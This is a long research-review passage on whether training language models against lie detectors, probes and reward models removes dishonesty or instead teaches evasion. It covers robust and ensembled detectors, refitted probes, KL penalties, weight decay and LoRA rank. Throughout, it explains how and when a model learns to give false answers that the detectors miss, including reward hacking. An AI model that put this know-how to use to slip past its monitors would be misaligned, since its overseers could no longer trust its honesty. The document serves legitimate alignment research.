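A model that passes every detector of a fixed size may therefore still behave very differently from how its developers want. Every photograph the generator returns is real and only the variety is missing, so the theorem doesn't show that individual lies would get through. It is more relevant to a model's behaviour as a whole, such as whether the shop assistant can talk honestly about every kind of phone or has only learned a stock of safe answers. The theorem also shows only that such a generator exists, not that training will produce one. However, Arora and colleagues report that a follow-up study found this lack of variety in practice.

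A detector can also be too large. A discriminator of unlimited size can tell apart two samples from the same source by memorising them, so it would report a difference between two equally honest shop assistants. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) explains that the set of discriminators must be rich enough to distinguish different distributions, but small enough that the differences found in a sample also hold outside it. If the phone maker responds to evasion with a larger detector, it will generally need more labelled answers to fit that detector.

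## Do robust, multiple or continually retrained detectors make removal more likely?

Alternatives to enlarging a detector include making it robust to small changes, adding other detectors, and retraining it as the model changes. Each rules out some easy forms of evasion, but removal becomes the easier option only once every remaining form is harder for the optimiser to reach than honesty.

### Ten thousand small changes

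Suppose the phone maker's probe reads 10,000 activations and gives each a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, so its weight vector has length 1. Shifting every activation by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, lowers the score by 0.0001 per activation, or 1.0 in total. Shifting each activation up or down at random by the same amount would typically change the score by only about 0.01.

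If a linear detector has n equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, and the activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, its score also has a standard deviation of 1. Changing every activation by ε in the same direction moves the score by ε√n. When ε is 0.01, or 1% of each activation's normal variation, the score moves by 0.1 with 100 activations, 1 with 10,000 and 10 with a million. A move of 1 is about as far as ordinary answers typically lie from the average.

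Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this sum to explain why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Their linear classifier confused handwritten 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. The explanation may not carry over to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they respond in an unusually nonlinear way along the directions of such changes, but a linear probe does respond linearly to the activations it reads.

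A change counts as evasion only if it leaves the property in place. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), when the detector and the true distinction are both linear, evasion is possible if the example lies closer to the detector's boundary than to the true one, or if the two boundaries are at a large angle to each other.

### What a hardened detector responds to

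*Adversarial training* makes a classifier harder to fool with small changes to its inputs. At each step, the developer finds the small change to each example that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to label the changed example correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a neural network's error on adversarially altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, because random changes rarely align with the network's weights.

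Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a simple model to show what the hardened classifier learns. Each example has one strong feature, either 1 or −1, that matches the correct label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, whose average values are shifted very slightly towards the correct label. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.04 and with noise of standard deviation 1, ordinary training produces a classifier that combines them and is more than 99% accurate. But moving each weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong label reduces its accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without such changes, because it relies on the strong feature, which would have to move by 1 to change the answer.

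If the strong feature is close to the property itself, evading the hardened detector is almost as hard as removing the property. But the hardened detector also misclassifies one in 20 unaltered examples, and training can make those existing misses more common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in their example, where any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered data has at most 19% accuracy when an adversary can shift the features.

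The researchers then tested real image classifiers by repeatedly changing a photograph's pixels to increase each classifier's error, allowing much larger changes than in training. The result looked like a noisy copy of the photograph when the classifier was ordinary, but often like a different kind of object when it was hardened.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same effect to generate pictures. They started from random blurs and raised a hardened classifier's score for a chosen category until a recognisable object appeared. The process had to change the content of the image to get a high score from the detector. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found similar results with randomised smoothing, which hardens a classifier by averaging its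 decisions over noisy copies of the input. However, according to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the effect is strongest at an intermediate level of robustness and declines beyond it.

Some of the generated pictures also satisfied a detector without fully having the right content. One hardened classifier for horses and zebras led the process to change the background instead of the animal. The pictures scored 259 on a measure that rewards confident classification by another network, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. But they did much worse on a measure of distance from real photographs, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the first score was high partly because their pictures fooled the network used to compute it.

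Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four hardened classifiers more severely. They searched an image generator for 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently put in different categories, then asked 60 people to choose between those two categories. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures where it disagreed with another classifier. The majority choice of other people matched the same judgments at least 85% of the time.

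The four classifiers had to average 50% agreement with people, because a person can agree with only one of two classifiers that disagree. But a classifier that shared human categories would have scored above 85% and lowered the others' scores, and none scored that high. On pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree, the four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training had covered only small changes to natural images, up to 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel. For larger changes, that training does not determine where the boundary between categories should lie. Hardening a lie detector could similarly make it harder to evade with slight rewordings but leave it as easy as before to evade with an unfamiliar style of answer.

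It is also harder to say which changes a text detector should ignore. Changing every pixel slightly doesn't alter what a picture shows, but adding "not" can make a true answer false, and rewording the whole answer can leave it true. Research on language models has often focused on reward models instead. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proposes a method for making rewards robust when a model learns from a fixed set of answers, and describes earlier attempts, including a reward model that lowers its scores where its estimates are uncertain. *UMM-RM* (2025) cautions that a strengthened reward model can still have systematic biases.

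Developers have also tested hardened classifiers against people. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that experts spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype set of classifiers, meant to stop users from persuading a model to break its safety rules, and none found a universal method. This is encouraging, but training puts different pressure on a detector, because the optimiser can adjust the model after every score.

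### Several detectors with the same blind spot

If the phone maker uses several detectors and penalises an answer when any of them flags it, a false answer avoids the penalty only if they all miss it. Suppose each detector misses 20% of false answers and wrongly flags 1% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply. The third column of this table instead assumes that all the detectors miss the same 10% of false answers, and that their other misses are independent.

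| Number of detectors | False answers that all miss, independent errors | False answers that all miss, shared blind spot | True answers wrongly flagged, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 4.9% |

These rates describe the assistant's answers before training against the detectors, and training can raise them. If the assistant writes eight false answers to a question, the chance that at least one evades all three detectors is about 6% when the detectors are independent and about 57% when they have the shared blind spot. Independence therefore delays the discovery of an evasive answer, but over thousands of questions even a 6% chance produces plenty of evasive answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

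Detectors fitted to similar data are also unlikely to be independent. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, every classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on the same weak features, so changes that fool one also fool the others.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. A reward model works like a detector with the sign reversed, since a high score is supposed to mean a good answer. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

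The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed on unusual answers. Two models from different original training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, both for summaries and for helpful replies. An *ensemble* of five reward models, which combined their scores, for example by averaging them, was used to choose the best of several summaries. A separate evaluator preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 90% of the time when the five models came from different original training runs, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead.

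In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced exploitation but did not end it. Sometimes the reward rose while the evaluator's score fell. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose models came from different original training runs. A second evaluator, which had not learned from the same human preferences, revealed more exploitation than the first.

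Training against the ensemble still produced some bad habits that no member penalised. In the preference data for helpfulness, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the original. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers, and here a more varied ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles give uncertain scores near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from their training data all the members can make the same mistake with high confidence.

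Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* describes reward models that share most of their parameters, and others that average the parameters of several models into one. It also cites evidence that small low-rank additions to a shared model resist reward hacking better than separate output layers do. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that the low-rank and averaging methods they knew of varied only the last stage of training, and that varying only this stage produced the less effective ensembles in their own tests.

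In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their combined verdict determined the reward. The reward changed more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as with a single judge. The strategies the model learned worked on all the judges.

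Detectors that use different evidence may share fewer errors than detectors that differ only in their random seed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two monitors, one covering a model's reasoning and the other its output, were harder to evade together than either was alone.

### Refitting the detector after each change

A developer can also respond to evasion by fitting a new detector to the changed model. Suppose the shop assistant would lose 8 points by being honest, and 2, 3 or 5 points by using one of three forms of evasion. Training leads to the form that loses the fewest points, the developer refits the detector to catch it, and training moves on to the next. After three refits, the outcome depends on whether any other option loses fewer than 8 points.

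If the only other form of evasion costs 12, honesty now costs less. But if another form costs 6 and no linear probe can detect it, training is likely to settle on that form, and refitting the probe won't reveal it. Training can also return to the first form of evasion if the maker fits each new probe only to the assistant's latest answers, because the new probe may stop catching that form. Keeping the older answers in the probe's training data, or the older probes in the score, makes this less likely.

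The erasure method INLP, short for *iterative nullspace projection*, shows the process in its simplest form. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it. In each round, they fit a linear classifier with weights w, then change each representation x to

x′ = x − (w · x)w / (w · w)

INLP projects each representation x to x′ so that w · x′ is zero, which removes everything that a linear classifier with weights w uses. It repeats this with newly trained classifiers until a new one can do no better than guessing. Each classifier's weights are at right angles to all the earlier ones, so later steps never undo earlier ones, and INLP never needs more rounds than there are dimensions.

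The researchers applied 35 rounds to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many older language systems. They labelled words as male or female by their position along the line from "she" to "he", so a linear classifier was, as expected, 100% accurate at first. After the last round, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a slightly more complex detector, a small neural network with one hidden layer, still recovered the label 85.0% of the time. The number of rounds doesn't show how many separate places held the information, since LEACE can defeat all linear classifiers in a single edit.

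*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the procedure to neural-network classifiers. At each round, it uses the classifier's gradient to move a representation towards the decision boundary. With a linear classifier, this is the same as INLP. The extension covers more forms of evasion, but the result still depends on which kinds of classifier the developer tries.

Training a model against a refitted probe is less predictable than INLP, because training can create a new way of representing the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues' INLP projections can only delete information, so whatever the neural network recovered was already in the word vectors. Frequent updates also don't guarantee that a detector will find the information that remains. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary learned throughout training and still missed information that a newly trained classifier recovered.

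Nanda, as quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, expects training against a probe to be more effective if developers regularly refit the probe. But he worries more about this than about training against a fixed probe, because it could leave developers with a model that is hard to probe at all.

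## How do KL penalties, weight decay and low-rank updates change the outcome?

Developers can also leave the detector as it is and restrict how training changes the model. A KL penalty discourages answers that the reference model would rarely give. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, and a low-rank update lets each weight matrix change along only a few directions. These methods measure distance differently, so an evasive model can be close to the original by one measure and far by another.

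### The best model under a KL penalty

Suppose that the reference model answers a question with y with probability π₀(y), and that this answer earns a reward of r(y). Training with a KL penalty looks for the new probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* sets out the standard solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer:

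r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this solution is the only one. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it for themselves. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. A large β then means that the evidence changes the belief only slightly.

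Let h be an honest answer and e an evasive one. The scaling cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

π*(e)/π*(h) = (π₀(e)/π₀(h)) · exp((rₑ − rₕ)/β)

Suppose the reference model for the shop assistant gives 90% honest answers, 1% evasive answers, and 9% false answers that the detector catches. An evasive answer gets 1 more unit of reward than an honest one. The middle column of this table shows the odds of evasion to honesty in the best model. The last column shows the same odds for a stronger detector that misses only one answer in 10,000.

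| β | Odds if 1% of reference answers evade | Odds if 0.01% evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 245 | 2.4 |

The odds are even when

β = (rₑ − rₕ) / ln(π₀(h)/π₀(e))

The required β is 1/ln 90, or about 0.22, with the first detector and about 0.11 with the second. A stronger detector therefore allows a weaker penalty, but making evasive answers a hundred times rarer only halves the required β. Halving the extra reward for evasion also halves it.

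The earlier measure, reward forfeited plus β times distance, gives the same break-even point. A model that always gives the answer y has a KL divergence of −ln π₀(y) from the reference model, which is 0.11 for honesty and 4.6 for evasion. Honesty also forfeits 1 of reward, so its total is 1 + 0.11β, while the total for evasion is 4.6β. The two are equal when β is about 0.22.

### The penalty protects whatever the reference model does

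The next table compares the honest reference model with one that lies 99% of the time. The detector catches about nine in ten lies from either model. As in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the rewards are 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

| | Honest reference: honest / evasive / caught | Lying reference: honest / evasive / caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% / 1% / 9% | 1% / 9% / 90% |
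| β = 5 | 93% / 1% / 6% | 1% / 15% / 83% |
| β = 1 | 96% / 3% / 1% | 3% / 65% / 32% |
| β = 0.2 | 38% / 62% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |

With the honest reference, a β of 1 removes more than half of the lies. With the lying reference, no β raises honest answers above 3%. A strong penalty preserves the lies the detector catches, and a weak one replaces them with lies it misses. Even if evasion and honesty received the same reward, the lying reference would keep evasion nine times as common as honesty.

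The KL penalty also favours the evasive answers that were most likely in the reference model. If two evasive answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the penalty coefficient β is.

This is a problem for the phone maker, because the assistant had already learned to lie from customers' ratings before training against the detector began. A copy from before those ratings would be more honest, but the penalty would then also discourage anything useful the assistant had learned since. Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use a trusted, honest reference, although the reference model in the 2026 follow-up often lied.

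Even a KL penalty towards an honest reference model doesn't remove a property completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the best model under such a penalty still gives some probability to every answer the reference model can give, because the exponential in the formula for that model is never zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an unreliable checker and finds that any KL penalty keeps the share of bad answers from reaching 0% or 100%. The share settles near the reference model's own when the penalty is strong, but close to 100% when the penalty is very weak and the checker's errors favour bad answers.

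### Why real training can differ from the formula

The rewards in the formula are those that training actually uses. With Cundy and Gleave's nominal rewards and their default β of 0.1, the formula would favour evasion unless the reference model gave at least 22,000 honest answers for every undetected lie. Training with their better detectors still produced honest models, partly because the reward model failed to recognise most undetected lies. If it scored such a lie only 0.2 above the truth, for example, about seven honest answers for every undetected lie would be enough to favour honesty.

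The formula also assumes that the model can produce any probability distribution, which a real network may not be able to do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the network can't reach the best distribution, training tends to collapse onto a few well-rewarded answers. The prediction is qualitative, but it would fit the repetitive template that Cundy and Gleave saw at their lowest values of β.

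The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the length of the text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) sums the penalty over the positions in a model's reasoning and leaves out the final answer, so a model that departs from the reference at a fixed share of those positions incurs a larger penalty when its reasoning is longer. A penalty summed over the words of an answer would work the same way. If an evasive style adds 0.5 to the KL divergence at every tenth word, it adds 20 over a 400-word answer. At a β of 0.1 the penalty is 2, which is more than the extra reward of 1 for evasion. The penalty for changing a single "no" to "yes" is the same however long the answer is. The protection is weaker if developers average the penalty over the words instead of summing it, or if the reference model would itself continue in the evasive style once an answer has begun that way.

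Developers might get similar protection by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which a KL penalty gave a higher measured reward than early stopping at the same KL divergence, but no higher true reward. This matters because, as Cundy and Gleave note, developers of reasoning models have been lowering β, and it is unclear whether a strong penalty is practical for the largest models.

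### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward sometimes contains very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. It shows that the outcome depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

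Suppose that after training, a fraction 10/t of the model's answers earn a reward of at least t. This raises the average reward by roughly 10 or more, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires if the reference model's chance of earning at least t is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (not heavy-tailed).

| Reward t | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
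|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors and true value is light-tailed, such a model is no more valuable than the reference. A KL penalty can't prevent this at any fixed β.

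Weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other. But a detector's errors are unlikely to be independent of what the developer wants. In the phone shop, customers rate a false yes higher because it is good news.

Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward for each answer. A probe's score after σ lies between 0 and 1, so a penalty based on it is bounded, unlike one based on the weighted sum before σ. Capping the reward doesn't prevent ordinary evasion. No reward in the shop example exceeds 2, and evasion still wins when β is low.

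Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high rewards found only text that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best of this text in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest that heavy tails were not a problem for those two models, but they don't cover later reward models or lie detectors.

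Kwa and colleagues also caution that the models in their proof are only one family of high-scoring models, and that training may not find them. They think it's more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing.

### Small changes that add up

A KL penalty compares the actions that the trained model and a reference model would take in the same situation. An agent that takes many actions can stay close to the reference on each one and still end up in very different situations. Suppose an automated system gives insulin doses that vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and training lowers the average dose by 0.1 units. The KL divergence for each dose is only 0.005. If the shortfalls added up, the total after 400 doses would be 40 units too low, which is twice the total's usual standard deviation.

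Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising differences in the states an agent visits instead. They start from a measured reward that has a correlation of r with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. They then prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (measured improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both improvements are measured relative to the reference model, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between how often the two models visit each combination of state and action. If the measured reward improves by one standard deviation and r is 0.9, the true reward is certain to improve as long as χ² is below 5.3. If r is 0.6, χ² must be below 1.6. As with the KL formula, a better detector lets the model move further safely, provided that the detector is better on the reference model's own behaviour.

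The chi-squared divergence also penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than the KL divergence. If a model does something 1,000 times as often as the reference, each occurrence contributes about 7 to the average that gives the KL divergence, but 999 to the average that gives χ². In the heavy-tailed example above, χ² would stay at about 100 in every row instead of shrinking towards zero, although an even heavier tail could make it shrink too.

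Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches in several simulations. The table shows the true reward for the best version of each penalty (higher is better).

| Simulation | Reference | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
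| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as on actions |

In the traffic simulation, the measured reward was the cars' average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway moving and left other drivers stuck. Either penalty largely prevented such failures, but in the glucose and pandemic simulations, only the penalty on states clearly improved on the reference.

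The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which developers can't usually do. They also estimated the difference in visited states with a second network, because it can't be calculated directly. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so switching between them wouldn't help the shop assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the switch to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Kwa and colleagues' result still applies if developers compare the states using KL divergence.

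### Weight decay pulls towards zero

Weight decay adds ½α‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ is the model's parameters and α sets the strength of the decay. With ordinary gradient descent and a learning rate of η, each step multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηα before adding the usual update. A parameter that no longer affects the reward therefore shrinks towards zero, even if it was large when this stage of training began.

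*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) describes L2-SP, which penalises distance from the pretrained parameters. L2-SP would preserve parameters left over from a lying habit the model no longer uses, whereas weight decay would slowly erase them.

Weight decay can erase unused parameters too slowly to matter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient α of 0.1, each step shrinks an unused parameter by one part in a million, so 10,000 steps shrink it by about 1%. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the same α, 10,000 steps would shrink it by about 63%.

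A property that still earns reward can persist through weight decay indefinitely. Suppose lying adds 1 to the shop assistant's reward and uses parameters whose squares add up to 5. With an α of 0.1, the weight decay penalty on those parameters is 0.25, so lying is still worthwhile. If lying stopped earning reward, the same penalty would favour removing it, but only if those parameters did nothing else useful.

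The best evidence that weight decay can replace one internal mechanism with another comes from *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A memorising circuit and a general one can both answer every training question correctly. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more *efficient* than another if it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters.

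The memorising circuit has to store each new example, so unlike the general circuit, it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. With enough examples, the general circuit is more efficient, and weight decay shifts strength from the memorising circuit to the general one. This shift takes a long time because the network learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

Varma and colleagues tested this explanation by taking networks that had already learned the rule and training them further on only some of the examples. They predicted that memorising would become more efficient again below a critical number of examples. Accuracy on new questions did fall sharply around a particular training set size, from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy.

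Similarly, an honest model and an evading one can both satisfy a detector. By the same reasoning, weight decay would work against an evading model that needs a separate trick for each product, because each new product would require more parameters, but it would have less effect on one disguise that works for every product. The reversal also suggests that if an assistant became honest because a general rule was more efficient, further training on a narrow set of questions might undo the change.

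The grokking experiments don't show whether weight decay makes removal more likely than evasion, because Varma and colleagues didn't train any of their networks against a detector. Both circuits in the experiments reached the same training score, which may be why the strength of the decay didn't affect the outcome. An undetected lie scores higher than the truth, so the strength of the decay could matter in that case. Grokking also sometimes happens without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is therefore incomplete.

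Weight decay during a model's original training may also affect how it responds to later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that weight decay made models of up to 4 billion parameters more adaptable. This could make it easier to train a model to be honest, but also easier to train it to evade a detector.

### One direction or many

In LoRA, the most common form of low-rank update, developers freeze each original weight matrix W and train two much smaller matrices, B and A:

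W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If B has r columns, the update has rank at most r. For an input x, the update changes the matrix's output by γBAx, which is a linear combination of those r columns. A rank-1 update can therefore move the output along only one direction, though how far it moves can depend on the input.

A linear probe's score depends on only one direction, so a rank-1 update is enough to change it. Removing the property may take a higher rank. Suppose the assistant's false answers about waterproofing, batteries and cameras each depend on a different direction in the output of one matrix. An update to that matrix alone would need a rank of at least 3 to cancel all of them. Limiting the rank to 1 or 2 would therefore favour evasion, since the update could still lower the probe's score but couldn't cancel all three directions.

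A property spread over many activations isn't necessarily hard to remove with a low-rank update. If false answers always shift 50 activations in the same proportions, the shifts form a single direction, and a rank-1 update can cancel them all. A higher rank is necessary only if the shifts vary independently between answers. Developers also usually update many matrices at once, and a small change in an early layer can have wide effects in later ones, so we can't infer from the rank of each update how many ways the whole model can change.

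In reinforcement learning, even a very low rank leaves room for complicated changes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 updates matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. It explains this by estimating that, at about one bit per answer, 32 answers to each of 10,000 problems provide 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 update to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. A low rank is therefore unlikely to prevent evasion just by leaving too little capacity to learn it. A 2026 review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, also describes LoRA as surprisingly competitive in reinforcement learning.

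Low-rank updates and full fine-tuning also perform similarly in other kinds of training. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With well-chosen learning rates, LoRA was 84.45% accurate and full fine-tuning was 84.07% accurate. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found that updates of rank 8 and 64 reached the same stage of a reasoning task as full fine-tuning with similar amounts of computation, though it ran each version only once. However, Thinking Machines found that low ranks fell behind in supervised training on large datasets.

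Two fine-tuning methods can produce similar performance while changing the model's internals differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods it compared produce weight matrices with very different structures. In one reinforcement learning comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA also changes a model's word probabilities less.

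In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) examined whether a low rank can partly replace a KL penalty. For a one-layer network, they derived an upper bound on KL divergence that rises with rank. In short training runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, KL divergence also rose with rank, and LoRA without a KL penalty maintained the models' accuracy on reasoning tasks. They call the results exploratory and warn that small changes in early layers of a deep network can grow into large changes in its output. If a low rank does keep a model close to its starting point, the effect on honesty should again depend on whether the starting model was honest.

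None of these comparisons involved training a model against a detector and then checking whether the property had gone. Cundy and Gleave did both, but they used rank 512 for every model they trained this way, so their results show only that honest and evasive models are both possible at that rank. A direct test would be to train copies of one model against the same detector at several ranks and check their answers against the facts. The KL divergence would also have to be equal across the copies, since otherwise a difference in honesty might come from how far each model had moved rather than from its rank.

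## Does it matter whether the detector steers training or only checks the result?

A developer can use one detector in several ways. The phone maker could run gradient descent through its lie detector, add the detector's reading to the shop assistant's reward, use the detector once to choose training examples, or keep it out of training and test the finished assistant with it. The detector starts out equally accurate in every case, but some uses give the optimiser more information about it than others. The more information the optimiser gets, the more easily it can find false answers that the detector misses.

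### What each use reveals

This table runs from the most revealing use to the least.

| Use of the detector | What training receives from it |
|---|---|
| Gradients through the detector | For each example, how the reading would change if each activation moved |
| A reward from the detector | One number for each answer the current model writes |
| A ranking of fixed samples | One choice per question, made before training begins |
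| A reading on a frozen copy of the model | A score for the words of an answer, but nothing about the trained model's own activations |
| A final pass or fail | Nothing during training, and one bit at the end |

How much information training gets from a linear probe on 4,096 activations depends heavily on how the probe is used. The gradient of the probe's score s with respect to the activations is s(1 − s)w, where w is the weight vector, so a single example gives the direction of w. Someone who saw only the scores would need 4,097 of them, from suitably different states, to work out the weights and the constant. If the probe picks the best and worst of five answers, there are 20 possible picks, so each question supplies at most 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). A final pass-or-fail test supplies at most one bit for an entire training run. Training doesn't solve for the weights, but these figures indicate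 how much information it has to work with.

The frozen copy has no fixed place in the order, because developers can use its readings as a reward or for ranking. But it always stops the trained model from evading the detector by representing a lie differently, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

An optimiser that learns less about a detector might also find evasions that work on more detectors. In the discussion below *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one commenter guesses that gradients through a probe will mostly just break that probe, while reinforcement learning will produce evasion that works on other probes too. Nanda, who wrote the post, replies that he would rather find out by experiment. In the post, he lists how hard it is to break a probe without gradients as something he doesn't know.

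### Choosing examples with a probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried two of these uses on the same small model, Google's open Gemma-3-1B. They chose a version without safety training because the safety-trained version rarely wrote anything toxic. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe read the activations of one layer, averaged over the answer. They fitted each probe to 500 answers that a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

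In one experiment, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers used the probe to select the least and most toxic answers in each group, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they also selected pairs with the text classifier. They measured toxicity on 100 new comments and tested both held-out and retrained probes on the trained model.

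| What picked the pairs | Toxic answers | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the probe's choices reduced toxicity by more than a third, and probes could still detect most of the toxic answers that remained. Even the probes used in training kept an AUROC of at least 0.977. Those probes had scored the answers only once, using the original model's activations, so the training data contained no information about how they would score the changed model's activations. This may be one reason they still worked.

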